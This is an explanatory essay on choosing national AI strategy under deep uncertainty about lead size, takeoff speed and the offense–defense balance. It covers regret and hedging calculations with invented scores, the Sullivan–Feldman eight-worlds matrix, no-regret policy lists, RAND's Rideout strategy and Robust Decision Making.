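# Hedging AI strategy under deep uncertainty about lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance

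## Choosing an AI strategy when three things are unknown

An AI strategy is a plan by a government, company or other organization to steer how artificial intelligence develops and who gets to use it. A government might back its leading developer in the hope of reaching the most powerful systems first. It might instead agree with its rivals to develop AI more slowly, or try to make capable systems as widely available as possible. Each of these plans makes sense in some futures and does harm in others, and nobody knows which future is coming. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that experts don't agree on a trajectory for AI progress even through 2030, and that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, works with a set of plausible scenarios. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, expects AI to greatly influence geopolitics but says that this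 influence depends on the technology's trajectory.

The choice of AI strategy depends especially on three unknowns: how large the leader's lead is, how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research, and whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### Lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance

The lead is how far the top AI developer or country is ahead of the next, in time or capability. If the runner-up needs a year to match what the leader has today, the lead is one year. A developer with a year's lead can pause for six months to test a worrying system and still be ahead afterwards. If its lead is only six weeks, a rival who may test nothing will overtake it during the pause, so pausing makes sense only if the rival pauses too.

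In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Sullivan and Feldman point out that government AI policy depends on assumptions strategists rarely state. People who want the United States to concentrate on the most advanced systems assume that one breakthrough leads to the next and that other countries will struggle to copy them. Those who would rather spread American systems around the world often assume the opposite.

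Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. It is separate from when AI reaches human level, since a late arrival could still be followed by a fast takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organization RAND, explains that researchers measure takeoff speed in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls decades to centuries "slow", months to years "moderate" and minutes to days "fast". The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. A three-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and may well be slow on Christiano's.

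Sarma and colleagues describe three expectations about takeoff speed. On the gradual view, AI speeds up AI research by increasing amounts, and outsiders see the effects of each step before the next. On the rapid view, AI takes over most AI research and then makes years of progress in months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before anyone outside notices. The third view expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas, so a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. A regulator who knew that takeoff would be gradual could watch each generation of systems and write rules as problems appeared. If takeoff were rapid, the rules, tests and agreements with rivals would have to be in place before it began.

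Takeoff speed also changes how much a lead matters. A six-month lead is a small gap in capability when progress is slow, but a very large one if years of progress happen in those six months.

The offense–defense balance is whether a given effort with AI helps attackers or defenders more. For example, intruders and the engineers who maintain software can both use an AI system that finds software flaws. If engineers repair flaws faster than intruders exploit them, wide release makes everyone safer, and restricting the system mostly hurts defenders. If intruders are faster, wide release helps them attack, and the developer does better to hold the system back. Sarma and colleagues stress that the balance also depends on how hard a capability is to exploit in the real world, so tests of what a system can do will not settle which case holds. The balance may well differ between computer security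 and biology.

A situation is one combination of lead, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance. If each has only two values (a wide or narrow lead, a fast or slow takeoff, an advantage to offense or defense), there are eight situations. This is a useful simplification, since real leads and speeds vary by degree.

### Deep uncertainty, and ways to plan under it

AI strategists, unlike roulette players, do not know the odds of the outcomes they face. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND book on long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects the forces shaping the future, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes.

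All of this applies to AI. Researchers disagree about the model, since some think that automating research will speed it up enormously and others think that bottlenecks will offset the gain. They have no track record for estimating the odds, because no forecast of human-level AI has come due yet. On values, Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. More data may not resolve these disagreements, since the same study reports that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions about risk and timing.

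According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), planners who ignore deep uncertainty tend either to deadlock because they cannot agree on assumptions, or to commit to one set of assumptions and end up with a plan that fails if those assumptions turn out to be wrong.

The usual alternative to a best guess is a robust strategy, which does acceptably in most situations but may be best in none. Lempert and colleagues contrast it with an optimal strategy, which does best under one fixed set of assumptions. A robust strategy can also fail, and Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, argues only that it will probably fail more gracefully than a plan tuned to other circumstances.

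A no-regret action must meet a stricter test: it must leave one better off in every situation considered, even after subtracting its cost. Sarma and colleagues recommend that, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends and forums for international coordination. It is hard to say whether these pass the test, because the money and people they require could be used elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues themselves set out the objection that one can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, while nobody can count the innovations that a premature rule prevented.

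An adaptive plan sets out a first step and the conditions for changing course. Popper describes it as a series of if–then statements in which planners decide beforehand what to watch for and how to respond. The measure they watch is a signpost, and the value at which the plan changes is a trigger. As an example of a trigger, Sarma and colleagues say that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) proposes a similar playbook that assigns a plan to each set of observations about the world.

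Lempert and colleagues think that the approaches are easy to combine and that adaptive plans are the most common way to achieve robustness. But they warn that decisionmakers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so that they can put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government must choose among three strategies. It can push ahead, backing the leading developer and restricting access to the resulting systems. It can agree to a joint slowdown, in which it and its rivals build more slowly. Or it can spread and defend, getting capable systems to banks, hospitals, software maintainers and anyone else with something to protect. Each strategy gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it turns out in each situation. The scores are invented to illustrate the method, which is the only part that applies to real decisions. They are not evidence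 for any strategy, and other scores would favor other choices.

They rest on a few simple assumptions. Pushing ahead goes well when the leader is far enough ahead to take time for testing, and badly in a close race, where nobody stops to test. Spreading AI goes well when it favors defenders, and best when a slow takeoff also gives them time to install what they receive. A slowdown gives up some of AI's benefits to avoid the worst outcomes, and it is most valuable where attackers would otherwise have gained.

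Next to each score stands the regret, the gap between what the strategy yields in that situation and what the best strategy there would have yielded. In symbols, for strategy *s* in situation *w*:

regret(*s*, *w*) = max over all strategies *t* of score(*t*, *w*) − score(*s*, *w*)

| Situation (takeoff, lead, advantage) | Push ahead: score (regret) | Joint slowdown: score (regret) | Spread and defend: score (regret) |
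|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, wide, offense | 80 (0) | 50 (30) | 10 (70) |
| Fast, wide, defense | 80 (0) | 50 (30) | 40 (40) |
| Fast, narrow, offense | 10 (50) | 60 (0) | 10 (50) |
| Fast, narrow, defense | 10 (40) | 50 (0) | 40 (10) |
| Slow, wide, offense | 50 (10) | 60 (0) | 20 (40) |
| Slow, wide, defense | 60 (20) | 50 (30) | 80 (0) |
| Slow, narrow, offense | 20 (50) | 70 (0) | 20 (50) |
| Slow, narrow, defense | 20 (70) | 50 (40) | 90 (0) |
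| Average at equal odds | 41.25 | 55 | 38.75 |
| Worst case | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Largest regret | 70 | 40 | 70 |

One way to choose from such a table is to take the strategy with the highest average, which requires odds; here each situation gets one chance in eight. Another is to take the strategy whose worst case is least bad, which requires no odds. A third rule, which Lempert and colleagues take from the statistician L. J. Savage, is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The slowdown ranks first among these three strategies under every rule.

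It would not satisfy everyone. Lempert and colleagues mention entrepreneurs, and leaders seeking to redress a grievance, who care most about the few futures in which they could gain a great deal. Such people would choose to spread and defend, because its best case is 90.

Regret compares a strategy's result with the best result available, so a strategy can have zero regret and still do poorly, as Popper notes in general terms. In the table, when takeoff is fast, the lead is narrow and defenders have the advantage, a slowdown has zero regret but scores 50, which is lower than the best score in any other situation.

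Unlike the three strategies, a no-regret action would not lower any score in the table. Suppose better testing of AI systems added 5 points, after its cost, to every score. The government could fund it without first resolving its uncertainty about lead, takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance. Choosing among the strategies would remain just as hard, because the gaps between their scores would not change.

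### What a hedge costs and when it pays

A hedge limits the loss if the favored guess is wrong. Suppose the government can keep all three strategies open until it learns which situation it is in, then switch to the best strategy for that situation. If delay and unused preparations take 25 points off the best score in each row, the hedge scores 55, 55, 35, 25, 35, 55, 45 and 65. Its average is 46.25, its worst case is 25 and its largest regret is 25.

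A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret now chooses the hedge, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 40 for the slowdown. One who goes by the average or the worst case still chooses the slowdown.

In four of the eight situations, the slowdown is already the best strategy, and the hedger loses 25 points finding that out. In the other four, the slowdown loses 30, 30, 30 and 40 points, while the hedger again loses 25 each time. The hedger therefore has the smaller maximum regret (25 points against 40), but the slowdown has the smaller average regret (16.25 points against 25).

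The figure of 16.25 is also the value of perfect knowledge in this example. A government that always knew its situation before choosing would average 71.25, compared with at most 55 if it didn't know. At equal odds, the hedge is therefore worthwhile only if it means giving up less than 16.25 in payoff. Under the regret rule, the limit is 40. Under the worst-case rule, no hedge that means giving up any payoff is worthwhile, because a slowdown already guarantees 50 and even perfect knowledge yields only 50 in the least favorable situation.

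Here the hedge has option value, which is the value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge. Firms can estimate it with real options analysis, which, as Lempert and colleagues explain, borrows tools for pricing stock options to value flexibility in factories and research. A government gains from waiting only if it learns something before it commits itself. The same calculation gives the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if one learns something before choosing.

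In practice, the hedge's weak point is that the government may not learn the truth in time. Sarma and colleagues caution that on the shortest timelines there may be little chance to observe and then adjust, and that the most consequential decisions may come before the evidence. A fast takeoff raises the same problem. Suppose that in the four fast situations the government learns the truth too late and falls back on a slowdown, after already losing the hedge's 25 points. The hedge's average drops to 38.75 and its largest regret rises to 55, which makes the slowdown the better choice on all three rules. The case for waiting therefore depends partly on takeoff speed, which is one of the things the government is waiting to learn.

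A government can push ahead by itself, but a joint slowdown needs rivals to agree and keep their word. The scores in the table are based on the assumption that they do. If a broken agreement left everyone with 10 points in every situation, the slowdown would score lower on average than pushing ahead if its chance of failure were above about 31 percent.

Minimizing the largest regret also has known defects. Savage offered it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the odds, and for cases where everyone is sure that some strategy's largest loss would be acceptably small. Lempert and colleagues note that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and that a participant in a group decision can manipulate the result by misreporting the weight he gives to different futures. In the example, the regret rule would favor the hedge even if the four situations in which the slowdown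 disappoints had a combined chance of only one percent. The government would then have a 99 percent chance of giving up 25 points for no benefit.

The choice can even depend on how one scales regret. Losing 25 points matters more when the best available score is 50 than when it is 90, so some analysts divide the regret by the best score. On that measure the hedge's largest regret is 50 percent and the slowdown's is 44 percent, which puts the slowdown ahead again. Robustness depends on what score counts as acceptable, so a claim that a strategy is "robust" can't be judged without knowing the threshold. With a threshold of 50 points, the slowdown meets it in all eight situations and the hedge in four. With a threshold of 55, the slowdown meets it in three and the hedge still in four.

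### How far the odds would have to move

Giving each of the eight situations the same probability is convenient, but it expresses only ignorance. Lempert and colleagues suggest that under deep uncertainty it is better to ask how different the probabilities would have to be before the conclusion changed.

Let *p* be the chance of a wide lead, and keep even odds on the other two unknowns. Pushing ahead averages 67.5 with a wide lead and 15 with a narrow one. For the slowdown the figures are 52.5 and 57.5. The overall averages are therefore:

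push ahead: 15 + 52.5*p*

joint slowdown: 57.5 − 5*p*

The two are equal at *p* = 42.5 / 57.5, or about 0.74, so pushing ahead has the best average of all four options once a wide lead is more than about 74 percent likely. The same calculation for the offense–defense balance, with *q* as the chance that AI favors defenders, gives 15 + 47.5*q* for spread and defend and 60 − 10*q* for the slowdown. Spread and defend therefore has the best average once a defensive advantage is more than about 78 percent likely. If only the odds on takeoff speed change, the slowdown always keeps the best average. The value of learning each unknown by itself requires a separate calculation.

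With thresholds like these, advisers need to resolve a disagreement about probabilities only if it changes which strategy they recommend. Two advisers who put the chance of a wide lead at 40 and 70 percent can still recommend the same strategy. If their estimates are 70 and 80 percent, they would recommend different ones, because the threshold lies between the two. Popper regards agreement on decisions, even among people who dispute the assumptions, as the purpose of this kind of analysis.

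The sums so far treat the three unknowns as independent, but they may not be. A fast takeoff could turn a small lead into a wide one. This matters because a hedge is worth most when the likely situations call for opposite strategies. In an extreme case, there are only two possible situations, each with an even chance. Either takeoff is fast, the lead is wide and offense has the advantage, or takeoff is slow, the lead is narrow and defense has the advantage. Pushing ahead, the slowdown and spreading then each average 50, while the hedge averages 60. Hedging still means giving up 25 points, but now the slowdown is never the right choice, and choosing blindly between the other two means losing 70 points when the guess is wrong.

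To decide where strategists should spend their effort, Stein-Perlman would weight each possible world by its probability times how much their work would improve it. He leans towards worlds where advanced AI comes soon, partly because future strategists can work on the ones where it comes later. He calls the piece exploratory and also wants the community to spread its attention. The averages in the table already multiply odds by scores, but they cover only the listed strategies, and work on a neglected situation might turn up a new one.

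The scores are as uncertain as the odds, so a real analysis would vary both, usually by simulating many futures on a computer. A table of scores also leaves out time, since it treats each strategy as a choice the government makes only once.

Anyone weighing a measure or commitment can ask what it is worth in each situation, how much is lost if the guess behind it was wrong, whether the people who took it can undo it, and which later choices it rules out. The rows of the table cover the first question and the regrets cover the second. The table has no column for the last two, on which the strategies differ a great deal. A developer that spreads its system by publishing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall the copies, and a later slowdown has to take into account everyone who holds one. Keeping the weights private this year leaves the developer free to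 publish them next year.

It sometimes helps to close off a choice deliberately. Lempert and colleagues observe that the most successful near-term strategies foreclose some options and leave others open, and that a party that visibly cannot change course may win concessions from others. In their example, an environmental study for a construction project wins wide support because all sides believe its findings will decide whether building goes ahead. If the builders could ignore the findings, opponents would have no reason to agree to the study.

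## Government strategy papers that plan for several AI futures

Former officials and research organizations have begun to write AI strategies for governments that start from several possible futures instead of one forecast. One example is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman previously built AI systems in the US government. They want Washington to stop betting on a single AI future and to test each policy against eight.

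### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman build their eight worlds from three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence (AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself), or level off for a long time at "bounded" systems that excel at some tasks and are weak at others? Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced systems, or focusing on using and imitating existing ones?

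| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead and develop at a safer pace |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and build resilience |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defenses |
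| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and push adoption at home and abroad |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the default infrastructure abroad |

World One would resemble an arms race and a space race, because whoever controlled the most advanced systems could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. The United States might then need a second Manhattan Project, with public money, military secrecy and perhaps new legal powers over industry. Officials would have to choose between a single developer, which is easier to guard, and several competing ones, which might build advanced systems sooner. The United States would also have to talk to China about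 the danger that either country loses control of its AI systems. Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement on mutual restraint plausible in this world but expect it to be fragile, since the two countries distrust each other and either could gain by cheating.

In World Two, where China is not racing, most of the emergency measures become unnecessary, and the United States can slow down unilaterally while safety work catches up. It still has to protect its model weights, chips and key staff, and Sullivan and Feldman would also have it stop China from buying the intellectual property of failed American AI companies. They expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence, which could make World Two much like World One.

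China is racing in World Seven, as in World One, but the advice is nearly the opposite. Secrecy achieves little when rivals can copy each advance, so the United States should get its systems into wide use before China does. It could pay for data centers abroad through the Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that invests in foreign projects, and might publish or widely license safe versions of important systems.

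Publishing the weights in World One is a riskier mistake than keeping systems secret in World Seven, because the government cannot undo it. Secrecy in World Seven loses customers, perhaps some of them for good, but the government can still reverse the policy.

### Export controls in four of the worlds

Export controls on advanced chips are a good test of the method because Sullivan and Feldman reach different conclusions about them in different worlds. In World One, they would tighten the controls as far as the government can enforce them, at every layer of the semiconductor supply chain, and work with allies to prevent evasion. In World Five, the controls are still valuable for slowing China, but officials must take care not to obstruct the deployment of American systems abroad.

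In World Three, the usefulness of American controls depends on why copying is easy. If China has developed its own chips and the software to use them, the controls are essentially useless. Chinese firms might instead catch up by stealing models, picking up new algorithms, or distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. The controls would then be less effective than in other worlds but would still delay them. In World Seven, the controls offer less benefit again, and in extreme cases they may backfire, because China would get around them by replicating American technology while the United States would have made its own technology harder to spread.

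Even an official who knew she was in World Three would therefore not know whether to keep the controls. She would also need to know how Chinese developers were catching up. That question is narrower than any of the three axes, and intelligence agencies can investigate it.

The controls also help determine which world the United States is in. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that tightening or loosening them makes catching up harder or easier for China, and that China's decision to race will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up is. Officials therefore cannot simply identify their world and then choose the policy that suits it. The policy is also not fully reversible, because a rival that builds a chip industry in response to a ban will keep that industry after the ban is lifted.

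### Starting from the likeliest world

Sullivan and Feldman recommend that policymakers start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each major proposal makes sense there. Next, policymakers should work out how to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, even if they think those worlds unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by sorting policies according to whether each one works in several worlds, whether the government can reverse it if its forecast changes, and whether it would do damage if the base case turned out to be wrong.

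The government would keep a plan ready for every world. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, would test policies against the matrix. Intelligence agencies would track how fast the most advanced systems improve, how quickly others replicate them and where China invests. They would use this information to update the odds of each world. When a different world began to look most likely, senior officials would recommend changes.

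One weakness is that the base case will probably be wrong. If the three answers are independent and an official is 70 percent sure of each, the chance that she has picked the right world is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. She needs to be nearly 80 percent sure of each answer for the base case to be as likely right as wrong. Sullivan and Feldman would presumably reply that this is why they add the other steps. But the strategy then depends mostly on the hedging, which they describe in much less detail than the worlds.

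Changing course when another world becomes "most likely" is also a poor rule, because the right choice depends on the stakes as well as the odds. In the example with invented scores, pushing ahead had the best average only once a wide lead was more than 74 percent likely, so a government that switched at 51 percent would have switched too early. But protection against a catastrophe can be justified even if the catastrophe is only 10 percent likely. Sullivan and Feldman name signposts but no triggers, and they don't state the worst result they would accept from a robust policy.

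In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan himself said that Congress tends to act on complex technical subjects only after an event such as a catastrophe or widespread job losses. A ready-made plan that needs new legislation may therefore go unused until after the harm it was meant to prevent.

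### What the three axes leave out

Sullivan and Feldman's axes overlap only partly with lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance. The first axis is how far AI will advance, regardless of how quickly. The superintelligence worlds therefore include both a fifteen-year takeoff, which leaves time to negotiate with China, and a three-month takeoff, which almost certainly doesn't. Sullivan and Feldman mention that some futures leave less time to build safeguards, but they don't treat those futures separately.

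Their other two axes help predict whether a lead will last. The ease of copying affects how quickly the lead disappears, and China's strategy affects how hard China, the main rival, tries to close it. Neither axis measures the size of the lead, which in World One could be three weeks or two years.

None of the axes covers the offense–defense balance, which could change the advice. In World Seven, the wisdom of publishing a system depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. In World Three, Sullivan and Feldman recommend better defenses against cyber and biological attacks, which will work only if defenders can keep up at a price the country can afford.

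They do say that planners can add axes, and suggest one that would distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence if superintelligence comes within reach. But each yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds. Adding takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance would bring the total to 32, and no government is likely to keep 32 plans up to date. A planner could avoid this by adding an axis only for decisions that depend on it.

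Sullivan said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that he spends less time on the most extreme possibilities because, although he takes them seriously, he finds them too hard to reason about at present. He also believes that work on nearer risks such as cyberattacks will build the skills governments need for the larger ones. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objected that this seems to assume a certain timeline. If takeoff is fast and comes soon, officials may face the largest risks before they have much practice with the smaller ones.

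### Two lists of no-regret actions

Other groups have looked for actions that a government can take without choosing among futures. On September 18, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, brought about 80 people to the US Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person. Its partner was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme technological risks, which also funded the event. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) contains six policy options that its staff drew from the discussion:

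- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and choose signposts that show when it is close;
- build the government's own capacity to test AI systems, and set safety standards for high-risk uses;
- plan for AI emergencies and rehearse them in wargames;
- set up secure channels through which AI companies can report incidents and emerging risks;
- create a coordination hub for the whole government, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center;
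- coordinate more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain.

In the detailed list, the Federation uses the phrase "no-regrets" only for planning and wargaming, which it says "could" be such an investment. In the summary and conclusion, it applies the label more widely, to actions that improve planning, awareness and coordination.

Participants thought a centralized Manhattan Project for AI would be infeasible and possibly counterproductive, because private companies do most of the research and do it all over the world. Sullivan and Feldman would at least consider such a project in World One. Several panelists thought companies were driving the current race more than governments were. If so, a matrix that tracks only China's strategy leaves out much of the pressure on developers, because American companies would keep racing one another even in World Two.

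RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies and ends with several no-regret steps as the first foundations of a national plan. According to a summary that ChatGPT wrote for *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a post on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the strategies aim at technological leadership, rapid adoption at home, control of global AI networks, domestic safety, benefits for Americans, and benefits for the world. These descriptions are approximate, since chatbots can misreport what they summarize.

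Unlike the eight worlds, which differ in what turns out to be true, the RAND strategies differ in their goals. This makes the no-regret test harder to pass. Funding AI in foreign hospitals, for instance, may be a good use of money in all eight worlds if the goal is to benefit humanity, but a bad one in several of them if the goal is American technological leadership.

Michael Mazarr has also named five steps that would make a society more competitive in the AI era, though he doesn't call them no-regret. The RAND newsletter *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists them as building AI competence in the public sector, spreading AI skills across society, using AI and targeted laws to improve the information environment, reducing bureaucracy, and supporting applications that widen opportunity.

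Sullivan and Feldman think their priorities will matter in most worlds, though the importance of each will vary: computing power, robotics, a strong scientific and industrial base, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and alliances. These priorities are therefore candidates for a robust strategy rather than no-regret actions.

### AGI Rideout

In their RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an overall strategy that does not depend on a forecast. They worry about an all-out race in which each country believes that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave its leaders as many long-term options as possible. Their strategy does not aim to win the race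 or to slow it.

One proposed US strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Once both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, for example on submarines, neither had much to gain by striking first. Similarly, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which may change rapidly. A rival that reached AGI first would then have less to gain from aggression, and the United States would have less reason to panic about coming second.

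Some other proposals require more of rivals. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang would have great powers enforce controls on AI by threatening to attack each other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to them, replaces these threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Rideout also calls for resilience but does not depend on mutual restraint, so the United States can begin it without China's consent. However, it gains no extra time, even if safety research needs two more years.

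Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and he expects AI agents to make such accidents more common. In his view, a country should therefore judge its AI strategy by net benefit, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson argues that a country that develops advanced AI later than its rivals could still benefit more overall if it manages this harm better.

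Some invented numbers show when that would be true. Suppose a leading country gains 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 40 of it to accidents, which leaves 60. A second country starts two years later but spends 5 a year on resilience and so halves its losses to 20. Its net benefit is 75 a year, and it catches up in total after ten years:

60*t* = 75(*t* − 2), so *t* = 10

If accidents reduce the leader's benefit by only 10 a year, both countries have a net benefit of 90, and the second never catches up. If they reduce it by less than 10, the second country gives up more for resilience than it saves. Jackson writes that resilience matters most in adverse futures and mainly protects margins in favorable ones. He calls it a hedge, which is the better word because a hedge may lose a little when things go well.

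The calculation also assumes that the leader's annual benefit stays at 100 for a decade. In a fast takeoff, the leader's advantage could grow every month, and the second country might not have ten years. This is a more serious problem for Rideout, because defenses that officials prepared before the takeoff may be obsolete after it. If the first country to reach AGI gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage, the second may have no effective defenses left. Frelinger and Mueller want their strategy to work whatever course AI takes, but it depends on that advantage being limited or slow to arrive.

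Rideout is most useful when the American lead is narrow or gone, since a country far ahead has less need to survive someone else's breakthrough. If offense has the advantage, protection becomes more necessary and more expensive. The strategy leaves most later choices open, because a country with resilient networks can still decide to speed up or seek an agreement. The military part is less neutral, because China may not be able to tell a system for countering its AI-enabled weapons from preparations for an attack, and could respond by racing harder.

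Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues that faster AGI development could make relations between rivals more stable. Her paper appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND helped to commission. If she is right, a government that only tries to withstand the race misses a chance to improve stability by speeding up development.

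### Which actions pay in every situation

The Federation of American Scientists applies "no-regrets" to steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring confident predictions about AI. This is weaker than the strict test, which requires a net gain in every situation. A step can meet the Federation's definition and still cost more than it is worth, as a bunker does for most people who build one.

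Testing the AI systems that agencies already use comes closest to passing the strict test. An unreliable system does harm whether takeoff is fast or slow, and knowing its faults helps both a government that wants to move ahead and one that wants to slow down. Basic AI competence among officials has similar advantages. Even for these measures, the demand on staff time is easy to underestimate, because governments have few people who can do this work. All six of the Federation's options would need those same people, so the whole list could take up much of their time even if each option may seem manageable by itself.

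Wargames are inexpensive and can reveal disagreements before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the US government after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was available, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. It is useful to learn this in an exercise, but a game whose designers assume such an advantage could also train officials to act aggressively when none exists.

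The drawbacks of reporting channels are less obvious. The Federation's panelists wanted companies to be able to report incidents without fear of "unclear or punitive responses." Companies will report more if doing so has no bad consequences for them, but a government that promises leniency gives up some of its power to punish negligence later. The government also collects descriptions of dangerous capabilities in one place, where a thief could find them. Both drawbacks would be larger if conditions favored attackers.

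Closer coordination with allies includes consulting them before major actions that affect AI supply chains. This delays action by a few months. In a slow takeoff it probably produces better policy, but in a fast one the delay could matter a great deal. Mazarr's proposed targeted laws to improve the information environment may restrict legitimate speech, and people disagree about how much that matters regardless of how AI develops.

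These objections do not show that the actions are bad. An action that costs little in good futures and helps a lot in bad ones may be well worth taking, just as fire insurance is worth buying. The "no-regret" label is a problem because it makes the action look free, so nobody has to compare its cost with the cost of anything else.

The Federation could fairly answer that it presented its options for discussion and never estimated their costs. Participants also held that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning, because serious risks could emerge quickly once AI systems become more autonomous. That is a good argument for committing some resources now. How much to commit depends on how likely those risks are and how much a late start would hurt, and participants disagreed about both.

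Vagueness probably explains some of the agreement. One speaker defined AGI as cognitive labor limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that could leave governments in a permanent fog, and a third as a system that automates AI research. All three could endorse capability-based definitions in general, but agreeing on a single definition would be harder. The meeting's rules barred quoting participants by name, and the Federation notes that no individual necessarily endorses any option, so outsiders cannot check how much the participants agreed.

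In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on goals. They argue that humanity needs a world in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough stability among rivals to build it. They intend these goals as a starting point for concrete strategies. Someone who wants to race and someone who wants to stop could both accept the goals, but each would claim that only their own policy achieves them. The disagreement is likely to return when the strategies assign money and powers.

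Sullivan leaves some details open because, as he argued in The Cognitive Revolution interview, nobody can be confident today about the right rules for AI, so government should prepare a set of tools and decide when to use them as the technology develops. This works if the tools exist when officials need them. The Federation describes the coordination hub as a body that would share information and plan for emergencies without directing AI development. That limit makes the hub easier for people with different forecasts to support. But in a fast takeoff, the hub might be the first part of government to see that a developer should stop, and it would have no power to stop the developer.

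## Stress-testing AI policies by computer simulation

Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds are about as many as officials can plan for by hand. A computer can test a policy in thousands of futures, and Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND and elsewhere have developed since the 1990s, is a method for learning from the results. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts run their models on hundreds to thousands of sets of assumptions, whereas a conventional study would look for the single best estimate. RAND uses the method in fields including water supply, energy and coastal protection, but almost nobody has used it for AI.

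### How Robust Decision Making works

Analysts first work with decision-makers to list the possible policies, the uncertainties the decision-makers can't control and the measures of success. The analysts also need a model that calculates how each policy would turn out. For a government choosing between pushing ahead and a joint slowdown, the uncertainties would include the lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance. The model would have to estimate, for example, how many more accidents happen when a developer with a four-month lead halves its testing.

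Next, the computer runs every policy in every future. A future is one full set of values for the uncertainties, such as a five-month lead, a two-year takeoff and a slight advantage for defenders. The result is a table like the earlier one of invented scores, but with thousands of rows. Analysts can then calculate each policy's regret, or count the futures in which it performs acceptably.

The third step, scenario discovery, is a statistical search for the conditions under which a policy fails. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a small group, such as those with the longest takeoffs, so that failures make up a growing share of what remains. Suppose a policy fails in 2,000 of 10,000 futures. The algorithm might find 1,200 of those failures among the 1,500 futures in which takeoff lasts less than a year and the lead is under four months. The policy fails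 in 80 percent of these 1,500 futures, which contain 60 percent of all its failures. A third condition might make the description more accurate but would make it harder to use.

Analysts then revise the policy to deal with those conditions and rerun the simulations. The new version may fail under other conditions, so they repeat the process until the decisionmakers can accept the remaining weaknesses.

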